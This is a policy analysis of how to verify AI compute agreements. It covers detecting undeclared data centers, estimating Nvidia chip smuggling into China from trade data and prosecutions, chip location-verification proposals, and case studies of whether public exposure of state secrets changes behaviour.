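Only four data centers in Clymer's sample were smaller than 10 MW, with capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be anywhere in that range. The classifier found every site above 10 MW, which is encouraging, but the strength of that evidence depends on the number of sites. If it had found 30 out of 30, for example, its true miss rate could still be close to 10 percent. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one analysis cannot establish the smallest detectable size.

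Recognizing known data centers is also easier than searching a country for unknown ones, because a search produces false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flags 1 percent of the buildings it checks would produce 1,000 false alarms in a country with 100,000 large industrial and commercial buildings, probably far more than the number of undeclared AI sites.

Ordinary data centers would add to the list. On the 2023 figures, even a perfect search for data centers above 10 MW would return 335 to 1,325 sites, and analysts would then have to identify those that contained AI chips. That range is only Pilz and Heim's 70 percent interval, and Koopmanschap and Barten say the count is probably too low because it misses company-owned and Chinese sites. Anyone searching electricity records could also mistake cryptocurrency mines for data centers. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, with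 a combined capacity of more than 10 gigawatts.

Analysts can narrow the list by comparing a building's cooling with its size, as Epoch AI did when it excluded one of the three zones at Horinger. This method works best for new buildings densely packed with AI chips. An older data center with some AI chips among its ordinary servers would be easy to miss.

All of this assumes that owners aren't trying to hide their sites. If they were, Koopmanschap and Barten think that hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e could not be ruled out, a range that would include a site as large as Horinger.

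### Adding to the images

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six largely independent layers of verification that governments could use to check compliance with an agreement on AI, for example one that limited the training of very powerful models. Three are technical: security features built into chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. The paper describes satellite images and open-source information only as "less robust" supplements.

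That ranking makes sense because images can help a verifier establish that a country has no undeclared data centers, but are of little use for checking what the declared ones are doing.

| Addition | What it could reveal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier records | How many chips exist and who received them | Cooperation from chipmakers |
| Thermal images | Whether cooling equipment is working | Sharp thermal sensors |
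| Electricity records | Large, steady loads | Cooperation from power companies |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Unknown sites, and what known ones do | People willing to talk, and protection for them |
| Inspections | The number and type of chips | Physical access |

Thermal images would be a natural next step at Horinger, because they could show whether buildings with spinning fans are also giving off heat. They would not distinguish AI from other computing, and neither would electricity records. But the records could still help identify a data center that looks ordinary from above, because its demand for power might be unusually high and constant.

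*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Inspectors would visit declared sites, count the chips and install cameras to check that nobody removes any. This needs no new technology, but governments would have to let the inspectors in. Future chips might report their location by measuring how quickly they exchange signals with servers in known places, if nobody could extract a chip's secret key and use it to fake its location.

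There is a good argument for this approach. Smaller sites have less distinctive cooling, use less electricity and employ fewer people who might reveal them, so most ways of finding them work less well. Records of individual chips do not depend on the size of the building. This matters because some proposals would cover very small sites. A draft treaty by Scher and colleagues (2025) sets its monitoring threshold at 16 H100s, about one six-hundredth of the scale at which Koopmanschap and Barten consider facilities mostly detectable. Scher and Thiergart also expect advances in distributed training to let many separate data centers act as one.

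Tracking AI chips is plausible because their supply chain depends on a few companies. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If every new chip went to a monitored site, inspectors would have to search for hidden capacity only once, when the agreement began.

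That first search would be difficult because it would have to account for chips already in use, including those that traders have smuggled into China. Records from foreign suppliers would probably not give a full count of Huawei's own chips. The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre* reports that DeepSeek is planning a large order of these chips for its site there, and that existing inventory could not supply a one-gigawatt data center. A rise in Huawei's output might therefore hint at the project, but verifiers would need delivery records from Huawei or access to the buildings to learn where the chips went.

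## Tracking Nvidia chips smuggled into China

A count of the AI chips in China has to include American ones as well as Huawei's. The US company Nvidia dominates the AI chip market, and Chinese companies still want its products despite US restrictions. Smuggled chips travel in crates and end up in ordinary server halls, so satellite images are little help in finding them. Researchers rely instead on trade figures, purchasing records, advertisements, interviews and court papers.

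### Which sales are unlawful

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it still barred Nvidia's two most advanced generations, Blackwell (which includes the B200 and B300) and Rubin, according to The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026). It also barred the older A100 and H100.

An H200 in a Chinese data center is no longer clear evidence of smuggling, though a B300 still is. Earlier in 2026 Washington began to allow H200 sales case by case, in return for 25 percent of the price, but few shipments won approval. China has its own objections, and in November its authorities stopped deliveries of 600,000 H200s, which piled up in Hong Kong warehouses, according to 24 Chasa's *Чипове на Nvidia за $3 млн. стигат до Китай през подставени фирми*, a Bulgarian article that cites Reuters.

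Until 19 November 2026, exporters could send any of these chips to Malaysia or Singapore without a license, and Chinese companies could lawfully rent them there, but forwarding them to China was illegal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a new rule now requires licenses for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except for buyers headquartered in the United States. The rule also covers chips for data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing capacity to Chinese companies. The threshold is the capacity of about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Nearly all the public evidence concerns shipments made before this rule.

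### A gap of $3.2 billion

In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smuggling would produce such a gap, because a Malaysian exporter without a US license had a reason to hide the destination, while a Chinese importer had little reason to lie to Chinese customs. China did not prohibit trade in the chips the United States restricts.

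In one American prosecution, 27 servers with H100 chips cost about $7.6 million, or $281,000 each. At that price, $3.2 billion would buy about 11,400 servers, or about 91,000 H100s at the usual eight chips per server.

However, the customs codes do not show whether the servers contained AI chips. HS heading 8471 covers computers, so it includes both a server with eight H100s and one that handles a company's email. Chips mounted on circuit boards may be declared under 8473.30, the code for computer parts, which also covers memory modules and empty cases. Dividing a shipment's value by the number of servers can help identify AI servers, since they cost many times as much as ordinary ones.

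The gap could also have an innocent cause. Importing countries usually record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they are going next. If a dealer in Hong Kong buys an ordinary server made in Malaysia and sells it to a buyer in Shenzhen, China may count it as an import from Malaysia, although Malaysia counted it as an export to Hong Kong. Epoch AI says only that the data are "consistent with" smuggling, and the data don't support a stronger claim.

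Statistics from Taiwan and Singapore have similar weaknesses. Taiwanese authorities accuse nine people of illegally exporting 130 servers with B300 chips, and 74 of those servers reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of up to 1.5 million Nvidia AI GPUs*. The suspects allegedly declared Japan as the destination, so Taiwan's trade figures would have shown exports to Japan. Other servers allegedly went through Singapore, Malaysia and Hong Kong on their way to China. Anyone who added up the exports of all three places could count the same servers three times.

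### Tenders, advertisements and interviews

Chinese public bodies publish records of some of their purchases. C4ADS, an American nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found records of universities and research institutes buying 56 Nvidia chips worth $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. The chips were often part of larger contracts with small local suppliers. These records can show who bought which chip, but not how the supplier got it. The amounts are also tiny, since $1.7 million would buy six servers at the H100 price above.

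C4ADS also found shipping records for $13.4 million of Nvidia chips that went through countries such as Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2022 and 2025. Only the first leg of this route is legal, although Tom's Hardware calls the route technically legal. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that US export law also applies to foreign resellers. They break it if they send a restricted chip on to China without a license.

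Advertisements suggest a much larger trade. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington policy institute, searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. Listings that stated the seller's stock averaged about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for separate cards. CNAS (2025) put the total implied stock at around 100,000 H100s in December 2024 but called the data "patchy and likely unreliable". Sellers may exaggerate, and several may be advertising the same chips.

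In late 2026 Chinese sellers were asking up to $3 million for a B300 server that costs about $550,000 in the United States, according to 24 Chasa. Smuggled chips had earlier sold for about 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. If buyers are paying anything close to these asking prices, supply has become much tighter.

Reporters have tested sellers' claims by talking to the sellers, and Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) collects their findings. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25. In August a New York Times reporter found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips and spoke to 11. One vendor described an order of 2,000 chips. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that over $1 billion of Nvidia chips had reached China in about three months, a period when the US government was also blocking the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese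 market. Reporters saw contracts and photographs of chips in China, which are better evidence than advertisements, but they could inspect only a small part of the trade.

Company records can expose unlikely buyers. Janford Realtor, a Florida company, bought Nvidia chips but never did any real estate business, according to the US Department of Justice, which alleges that it was a front for exporting 400 A100s to China. Records can also show that chips are missing. Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at its sites. The other 50,000 might have gone to China, been in storage, or been on their way to a data center.

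Occasionally someone detects the chips themselves. In October 2026 the Israeli security firm Lava identified 32 B300s on the network of China Telecom, a state-owned company, through Nvidia monitoring software that some operators leave open to outsiders. This is unusually direct evidence of which chips a Chinese company was using. But Lava could not tell where the chips were (Tom's Hardware, *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*), so the finding does not prove that anyone smuggled them into China.

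### The Earthmade case

On 1 October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a small company near Los Angeles. The US Department of Justice announced charges of conspiracy to break export laws, smuggling, and conspiracy to launder money in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Prosecutors say he sent more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore.

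The indictment describes one order in detail, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026).

| Record | What it allegedly shows | What it would prove alone |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase order | Earthmade ordered 27 H100 servers for about $7.6 million | A lawful purchase |
| Packing list | The servers went from the Los Angeles area to Kuala Lumpur | An export that needed no license |
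| Email to a Malaysian official | An associate wrote that all 27 had gone to China | That the associate said so |
| Bank records | Two Malaysia-based shipping companies paid Earthmade over $176 million in 2024 | Payments, not a destination |

Only the email connects these servers to China, and outside researchers lack the legal powers that investigators have to obtain private emails. Someone with commercial shipping records might have noticed a small dealer sending a lot of expensive equipment to Malaysia. That would have been a good reason to look further, but not evidence of a crime.

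The case became public long after most of the alleged shipments. Kovar (2026), in *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, reports that prosecutors date the exports to 2023 and 2024 and the listed payments to January through October 2024. The public learned of the last listed payment about two years after it was made. Prosecutors also say the conspiracy continued until at least mid-August, and TecnoAndroid's *Chip Nvidia in Cina* gives the year as 2026.

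None of this has been through a trial, and officials can claim more than the evidence supports. An FBI official said that Lui had sold the technology to "the Chinese government". Press reports describe sales to a buyer in China, in one case a company in Hangzhou, but nothing published shows that the government was the customer.

The evidence is stronger in a larger case, in which prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro in March 2026. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia ordered $2.5 billion of servers at the men's direction and that at least $510 million worth went to China (Associated Press, *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence*, 2026). In October one of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in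 scheme to divert AI servers*). His plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove that all $2.5 billion worth went to China or that the others are guilty. Another defendant, Super Micro co-founder Wally Liaw, has pleaded not guilty.

Court papers also describe sales that fell through, so adding up every order in an indictment would count servers that never left the United States. In one case, according to the US Department of Justice, a chipmaker could not verify the supposed customer in Thailand for 600 servers, and the buyer never completed the purchase.

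### From known cases to a total

To estimate all smuggling through the end of 2025, Epoch AI started with these cases and adjusted for the ones that nobody had caught. A simplified version of its calculation has four steps:

1. Add up the public allegations. They cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents (H100e). The Super Micro and Megaspeed cases account for 252,000 H100e of this.
2. Allow for chips that never reached China. Suppose that three-quarters of the Super Micro servers and half of the missing Megaspeed chips got there. That leaves about 190,000 H100e.
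3. Allow for false or exaggerated reports by multiplying by 0.8, Epoch AI's median for their accuracy. That leaves about 152,000.
4. Divide by the share of smuggling that becomes public. At Epoch AI's median of 25 percent, the total is about 610,000.

The fractions in step 2 are illustrative. Epoch AI ran many simulations using a range for each input, which gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The last step affects the total most. If 80 percent of smuggling becomes public, the total in this example falls to 190,000, and if only 10 percent does, it rises to 1.5 million.

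Nobody has measured the share of smuggled chips that is detected. Epoch AI chose its median estimate partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, for which it cites detection rates of 25 and 33 percent. Its report gives two upper limits, 80 percent in the text and 60 percent in a note. The Earthmade case supports some adjustment for undetected smuggling, because the alleged exports took place in 2023 and 2024 but were missing from Epoch AI's April 2026 list. The case would add only 3 percent to that list, since $300 million would buy about 8,500 H100s at $281,000 per server. If 25 percent is right, many more cases from those years should come to light, unless investigators never find them.

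Epoch AI made a second estimate from the Chinese market. It assumed there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, most of them selling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. At the geometric midpoints, 75 sellers with about 1,560 chips each would have sold 117,000. Epoch AI thinks such sellers handle about 82 percent of smuggled chips, which brings the total to about 143,000. For both years together, this method gave a median of 700,000 H100e. Epoch AI combined the two methods to reach a final estimate of 660,000 H100e, roughly a third of China's AI computing capacity.

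Other estimates use some of the same evidence. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers from that study, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk extended the CNAS estimate to 2025. The three results are close, but they do not independently confirm one another.

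The Institute for Progress, an American policy institute, assumes that China will smuggle 276,000 chips in 2026, according to Expansión's *Contrabando de chips genera daños de hasta 2,500 mdd* (2026). That is 4 percent of what American chipmakers planned to produce. Another figure for 2026 comes from SemiAnalysis, which said in November that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware had reached China.

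| Source | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 chips |
| Financial Times | April–July 2025 | Over $1 billion, or about 24,000 chips by Epoch AI's conversion |
| ChinaTalk | Through 2025 | 452,000 H100e (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Through 2025 | 660,000 H100e (290,000–1.6 million) |
| Institute for Progress | 2026 | 276,000 chips, by assumption |
| SemiAnalysis | Up to November 2026 | Over 1.5 gigawatts |

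The SemiAnalysis figure is hard to compare with the rest because the company has not explained how it converts chips into power. Tom's Hardware divides 1.5 gigawatts by the 1,000 watts that a B200 chip draws and gets 1.5 million chips, or about 3.8 million H100e. But if the 1.5 gigawatts also covers the rest of each server and the network, each B200 accounts for about 2,090 watts, which gives 717,000 chips, or about 1.8 million H100e. Even this is above Epoch AI's upper limit. Some of the difference may be new smuggling, since the SemiAnalysis figure covers most of another year, but outsiders cannot tell how much without knowing the company's method.

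### Nvidia's response

Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket". After Lava's discovery, a spokesperson told Tom's Hardware that recent court cases showed diversion of less than 0.5% of controlled products. The company also says it provides no service or support for diverted systems and has helped with prosecutions.

Nvidia's percentage may be accurate for the smuggling that has reached court. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon sold chips worth about 20 million H100e from 2022 through 2025. Half a percent of that would be 100,000 H100e. The $510 million of Super Micro servers that prosecutors specifically say reached China would be about 29,000 H100e at Epoch AI's conversion rate. But court cases can't show how much smuggling went undetected. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled chips is about 3 percent of the world's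 AI computing capacity, which is a large amount for China even though it is small for the chip industry.

### Knowing the buyer but not the location

Epoch AI also maintains databases of how many AI chips companies sell and who owns them. It works from revenue figures and earnings calls, since chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell to each customer. In October 2026 it added an explorer that uses customs records to estimate each country's share of chip imports. The databases are useful for judging the scale of smuggling. For example, Epoch AI estimates that in the third quarter of 2026 the chip company Broadcom shipped Google TPU chips with the computing capacity of 2 million Nvidia H100s, three times its central estimate of all the capacity smuggled to China through 2025.

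Sales records and ownership databases are of limited use for finding particular chips. Nvidia sells some chips directly to the companies that use them, but others go to server makers such as Super Micro and Dell, then to distributors, then to small resellers around the world. A record of Nvidia's sale to a server maker doesn't show the later sales. If a Malaysian company buys a server and secretly sends it to Shenzhen, a database may still list the Malaysian company as the owner.

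Even an honest owner may keep its chips in another country or rent them to someone else. Of the roughly 20 million H100 equivalents sold through 2025, about 9 million are available to rent, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, a practice that was generally lawful before November 2026.

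### Better records and inspections

American exporters already file details of their shipments electronically, but only government agencies can see them. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that approved auditors could get access and follow a random sample of chips from the manufacturer to the data center. They give this kind of check a low rating for effectiveness because smugglers can forge documents and auditors may have no right to see a foreign reseller's records.

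Inspectors can do better by checking serial numbers at the site, if they know which chips should be there. The US Commerce Department's export agency does not generally require companies to keep inventory logs. It did require logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers with a special pre-approved status. But the November 2026 rule abolished that status, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), so fewer companies may have to keep logs just as more need licenses.

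Inspections can also fail. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly showed a US official dummy servers with copied labels and serial numbers after the real ones had gone to China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors check whether the machines actually work. They also propose asking customers at short notice to return randomly chosen chips, which would be hard if the chips were in another country.

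### Chips that report where they are

Another idea is to use the chip itself to verify its location. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly and think it could be in use within about a year, though it would reveal little about chips in warehouses or on ships.

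Ordinary network delays make the method less precise. Suppose a smuggler moves a chip from Johor, in Malaysia, to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers away, and forwards the server's messages from Johor to Shenzhen. The detour adds about 26 milliseconds to the round trip. If round-trip times for chips still in Johor vary by 30 milliseconds, the server may not detect the move.

*5G CATS* (Rajaraman, Ladd and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a small 5G radio into the chip's package so that its replies don't pass through the owner's computers. In simulations, this reduced the timing variation to 2.6 milliseconds, which could still hide a detour of about 260 kilometers, and the system rejected every reply from a chip 300 kilometers away. A chip would also need a new permit after each check to keep working.

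The practical objections are serious. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated one chip on an otherwise idle network, but a real site might have thousands. Each site would need a private 5G cell run by an independent operator, and chips already sold could not use the system. It would also reject about one honest reply in a thousand. For a chip checked every minute, that is more than one false alarm a day, so the designers would pause the chip only until its next successful check and investigate repeated failures. Foreign customers might still refuse to buy chips that someone else can switch off, and Huawei would benefit if they did.

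Simpler tracking software requires no new hardware, but a smuggler can uninstall it. Nvidia has been working on a tool for locating its chips but had not released it by October 2026.

A chip in Johor would pass a location check even if all its users were in Shenzhen, so enforcing the new limits on renting chips would require audits of cloud companies' customers. Malaysia plans to make data centers disclose their chip imports and electricity use. If it published the figures, outside analysts could compare them with satellite images. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips, most of them thought to be B200s, would need about 100 megawatts of power, and the cooling equipment for that load is visible in such images.

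## Whether public exposure changes what states do

Exposing a state's secret can have five results, and a single case can produce several of them in turn. One is that the state stops what it was doing, which is often what the analysts who expose the secret hope for.

| Result | How exposure could lead to it |
|---|---|
| The state stops | Its leaders decide that continuing would cost too much now that others know |
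| Outsiders act | Inspectors, courts or foreign governments get evidence they can use, or their publics press them to use it |
| The state hides better | Officials learn from the published evidence what gave them away |
| The state carries on openly | With the secret gone, officials defend the activity or show it off |
| Nothing changes | The people able to act already knew, or have stronger reasons not to act |

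Public exposure did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine. Beijing has neither confirmed nor denied its missile silos and continues to build them. Evidence from wreckage and customs records helped governments restrict Russia's imports, though Russia rebuilt much of the trade. The clearest retreat so far was by a company, xAI, which began removing gas turbines from its Memphis site after public complaints.

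### Private images and public opinion

A government that discovers another state's secret can choose whether, when and how to tell the public. Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos (2021), in *Private Eyes in the Sky*, call this the "disclosure decision" and argue that commercial satellites now let private groups make it too. They tested the effect on public opinion with survey experiments, in which researchers give different information to randomly chosen groups and compare their opinions. Any difference between the groups comes from the information or chance.

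Commercial satellite images shifted opinion. They weakened or strengthened the effect of similar information from the government, depending on what they showed. An institute's images can therefore help or hurt a leader by supporting or contradicting the leader's claims.

After his 2018 summit with Kim Jong Un, President Trump tweeted that North Korea no longer posed a nuclear threat. Within months, the Center for Strategic and International Studies published satellite images of North Korean missile bases, and in 2019 new images showed the country restoring a missile site it had partly dismantled the year before. Trump eventually acknowledged that the North Korean arsenal had grown. The images made his original claim harder to maintain, but North Korea kept building missiles.

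Lin-Greenberg and Milonopoulos's experiments measure public opinion, which can affect a foreign state's actions only indirectly. Leaders can ignore it, especially on a subject few voters care about. The same two researchers write in Good Authority that satellite images can mobilize the public either for or against confrontation.

### How publicity can spread a violation

Most research on international rules assumes that exposing violations strengthens the rules. In *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, Carnegie and Carson argue that exposure can also encourage other states to break them, in two ways. In the first, which they call the pessimism mechanism, a government that learns many others are cheating may conclude that cheating would do little harm to its own reputation. In the second, the threat mechanism, a government that learns a neighbor is building a bomb decides that it needs one too.

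The threat mechanism applies mainly to arms and other matters where one state's breach endangers another. Carnegie and Carson note that human rights violations often pose little threat to other states, so exposing a prison camp carries less of this risk than exposing a nuclear program.

Their argument rests on a formal model with three states. State A may secretly break the rule. An enforcer, such as the United States, sees what A has done and decides whether to publish it. State B knows only what the enforcer publishes, and then decides whether to break the rule itself.

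To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose each state that complies is worth 10 points to B, a bomb is worth 6 points to B after its costs, and being able to match an armed A is worth another 8.

| | A has no bomb | A has a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| B complies | 20 | 10 |
| B builds a bomb | 16 | 14 |

Suppose state B would rather comply with a ban on nuclear weapons if state A has no bomb, but would rather build one if A has. If the ban's enforcer publishes nothing and B sees a 20 percent chance that A is armed, complying gives B an average payoff of 18 points and building gives it 15.6, so B complies. If the enforcer publishes proof that A has a bomb, B builds one too. The enforcer should therefore publish if it can make A give up the bomb or if B would not build one in response, and otherwise keep quiet.

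Carnegie and Carson compared this prediction with American decisions about 13 secret nuclear weapons programs, using declassified documents where they could.

| | Washington expected the state to give in | Washington did not expect it to give in |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk that others would follow | Published: Algeria, Libya | Published: Brazil, Argentina |
| High risk that others would follow | Published: North Korea, Iraq after 1990, Taiwan, South Korea | Concealed: Israel, India, Pakistan, Iraq before 1990, South Africa |

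Israel is the best-documented example of concealment. By 1969 the United States had concluded that Israel had a nuclear weapon, and American threats and offers of aid had failed to stop the program. Officials feared that if the weapon became an established fact, Egypt and Syria would ask for Soviet nuclear protection and later seek their own bombs, and that countries further away would refuse to sign the new Non-Proliferation Treaty. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, wrote that "public knowledge is almost as dangerous as possession itself". That September, Nixon and the Israeli prime minister, Golda Meir, agreed to keep the weapon secret. The New York Times reported on the weapon the next year, but American officials hoped that enough doubt would remain to restrain other countries.

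Washington publicized Brazil's nuclear program even though it did not expect the government to give in. American pressure angered both Brazil and its neighbor Argentina so much that they began cooperating on nuclear energy. Brazil dismantled its program in 1990, after the exposure, but Carnegie and Carson say that American publicity and coercion did not compel it to comply.

All 13 cases fit the prediction, but Carnegie and Carson rated the cases themselves and concede that other reasons could fully explain the American silence about Pakistan. The documents also show what officials expected publicity to do, which may differ from what it would have done. For example, the study classes North Korea among the states that Washington expected to give in, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

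Private satellite analysis makes it harder for an enforcer to hide violations. In the model, this has one advantage, because a state is less reassured by the enforcer's silence if it suspects the enforcer of hiding violations. Carnegie and Carson suggest that a monitor with less discretion, such as an international organization, might sometimes help. A research institute also has little reason to keep quiet for the sake of a treaty, but it might publish the kind of secret that, by their argument, Washington was right to keep.

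### Watching twelve villages in Darfur

Beginning in 2003, Sudan's government and allied militias burned villages across Darfur, in the west of the country. In June 2007, Amnesty International launched Eyes on Darfur, a project that put satellite images of 12 villages online and invited people around the world to watch the villages. Amnesty International (2007) said it wanted to put the Sudanese government "on notice". In theory, officials would order fewer attacks if they expected to be caught.

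Gordon's *Monitoring conflict to deter violence* describes a dissertation project that studied whether Eyes on Darfur reduced violence, as well as global trends in monitoring and the decisions of soldiers in the Congolese army. The description does not include a finding on Eyes on Darfur, an effect size or the number of villages compared.

The way Amnesty chose the villages makes it hard to tell whether satellite monitoring reduced attacks on them. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Satellites Aid Darfur Human-Rights Efforts* (2007), the villages had so far escaped attack but were in danger because they lay near water or other resources. They would probably have suffered more attacks than the average village even without monitoring. A simple comparison with other villages could therefore make the monitoring look harmful when it had no effect, or useless when it had helped.

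Twelve villages is also a small sample. Suppose each village had a one-in-three chance of being attacked without monitoring, so that four attacks would be expected. Even if monitoring did nothing, there would be an 18 percent chance of two attacks or fewer. A researcher who saw half the expected number of attacks could not rule out luck.

A better study would compare the 12 monitored villages with unmonitored ones equally close to water, before and after June 2007. Some of the data exist. A US Holocaust Memorial Museum report (2015) describes how researchers used old Landsat images to date the burning of villages in Darfur between 2002 and 2008, sometimes to within two weeks. But if attackers avoided the monitored villages and burned their neighbors instead, the comparison would make monitoring seem to have prevented violence that it had only moved.

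Reports from the ground introduce another error. *Advancing conflict research and response through satellite-derived data* (Sticher, Bara and colleagues, 2026) explains that most conflict data come from news and local reports, which cover some places far better than others and often miss burned houses. If a campaign draws attention to a village, people may report more of the attacks there, so violence appears to rise when only the reporting has improved. In Myanmar's Rakhine State, 13 percent of the reported deaths at the height of the killing had no location more precise than the state, too vague for comparing villages. Sticher and her colleagues used satellite records of fires to narrow down where those deaths probably occurred. Future studies of exposure could use this method to measure violence better, but the paper does not test whether exposure deters anyone.

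At least one place that Eyes on Darfur had identified as at risk was attacked. In December 2010, according to reports that Amnesty International (2017) cites, attackers burned the villages of Negeha and Jaghara in South Darfur, driving more than 7,000 people from their homes. Amnesty and its partners compared satellite images and found 819 damaged structures. The project therefore did not prevent every attack, but this case does not show whether it reduced the number.

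### The Satellite Sentinel Project

That same month, the actor George Clooney and the activist John Prendergast launched a more ambitious attempt, the Satellite Sentinel Project. It used frequent high-resolution images from DigitalGlobe to watch the border between Sudan and what would soon become South Sudan. Its founders hoped to help prevent a return to full-scale war.

Researchers at the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative did the analysis for the first 18 months. They found apparent mass graves at Kadugli while killings were reportedly still going on, and detected Sudanese forces moving to attack civilian areas in Blue Nile state. The International Criminal Court and the US Congress cited their reports.

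In *While We Watched*, Raymond, Davies and colleagues (2013) found no evidence that this work had changed how governments responded to the atrocities. The Enough Project, the advocacy group that publicized the reports, also admitted that neither documentation nor early warnings could "stop the violence for good". Both groups had reason to claim success, which makes their judgments more credible, but they were judging a single project with no comparison group.

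Raymond and colleagues give two main explanations. Readers could easily see the project as biased against Sudan's government, because the Enough Project and the charity that funded the work openly campaigned against that government. Officials also had their own satellites and intelligence, so they may have learned little from the reports. The analysts could not know whether their findings matched the secret intelligence.

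Officials may have had stronger reasons not to intervene. An aid worker who went to Darfur in 2006 recalls in Foreign Policy's *Satellite Surveillance Can Trace Atrocities but Not Stop Them* (2020) that the killings were already well known, yet the United States and Europe did little to stop them. The response was still weak after later satellite projects supplied much more evidence, although a lack of evidence had seemed a reasonable explanation at the time.

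### Natanz: a pause, then deeper tunnels

In August 2002 an exiled Iranian opposition group announced that Iran was building a secret nuclear site at Natanz. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security published commercial satellite images of the site and identified it as a probable uranium enrichment plant. International inspectors visited Natanz in February 2003 and saw centrifuges. In October, Iran told the British, French and German foreign ministers that it would suspend enrichment and accept wider inspections.

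The evidence that exposure contributed to Iran's October 2003 agreement to suspend enrichment is unusually good. In an estimate released in 2007, US intelligence agencies, drawing on secret as well as public sources, judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its work on nuclear weapons in the autumn of 2003. They attributed both the halt and the suspension mainly to the international scrutiny and pressure that followed the exposure of Iran's undeclared nuclear work. However, six months before the agreement, American forces had overthrown Saddam Hussein in neighboring Iraq after accusing him of hiding weapons programs. Iran had reason to fear it would be next, and exposure might have mattered much less without that threat.

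The pause lasted a little over two years. Iran resumed converting uranium in August 2005 and enriching it at Natanz in early 2006, and the UN Security Council imposed sanctions that December. Inspectors continued to visit, so the exposure improved outsiders' knowledge of the program for longer than it changed Iran's behavior.

Iran also dug deeper. In September 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another enrichment plant, Fordow, inside a mountain near Qom. After an explosion at Natanz in July 2020, Iran began tunneling into a mountain nearby. The main halls at Natanz were already underground in the original design, though exposure may have led Iran to hide its plants better. Fear of bombing is enough to explain the deeper tunnels, since rock protects a plant whether or not anyone knows where it is. That fear was justified, because American bombers struck both Natanz and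 Fordow in June 2025.

### The Xinjiang camps: from denial to defense

From 2017 China detained Uyghurs and other Muslims in camps in its western region of Xinjiang. Estimates of the number held often reached a million. Researchers found construction tenders on government websites, and a law student in Canada matched many of the sites to satellite images. Former detainees described what happened inside.

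In August 2018 a Chinese official told a UN committee that there were no re-education camps. In October Xinjiang's regional government changed its rules to authorize "vocational skills education and training centers", and its chairman defended them as a way to prevent terrorism. China was now arguing about what the buildings were for, and satellite images are much worse at showing a building's purpose than its existence.

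Attempts to conceal sites have also helped researchers find them. In 2020 reporters at BuzzFeed News noticed that Baidu Maps, a Chinese service, showed blank tiles over camps they already knew about. They checked other blank tiles against images from foreign companies and identified more than 260 compounds, built since 2017, that looked like fortified detention centers.

Foreign governments and the UN responded slowly. The United States, the EU, Britain and Canada imposed coordinated sanctions on Xinjiang officials in March 2021. Since June 2022, American law has barred goods from Xinjiang unless the importer can prove they were made without forced labor. The UN human rights office concluded in August 2022 that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.

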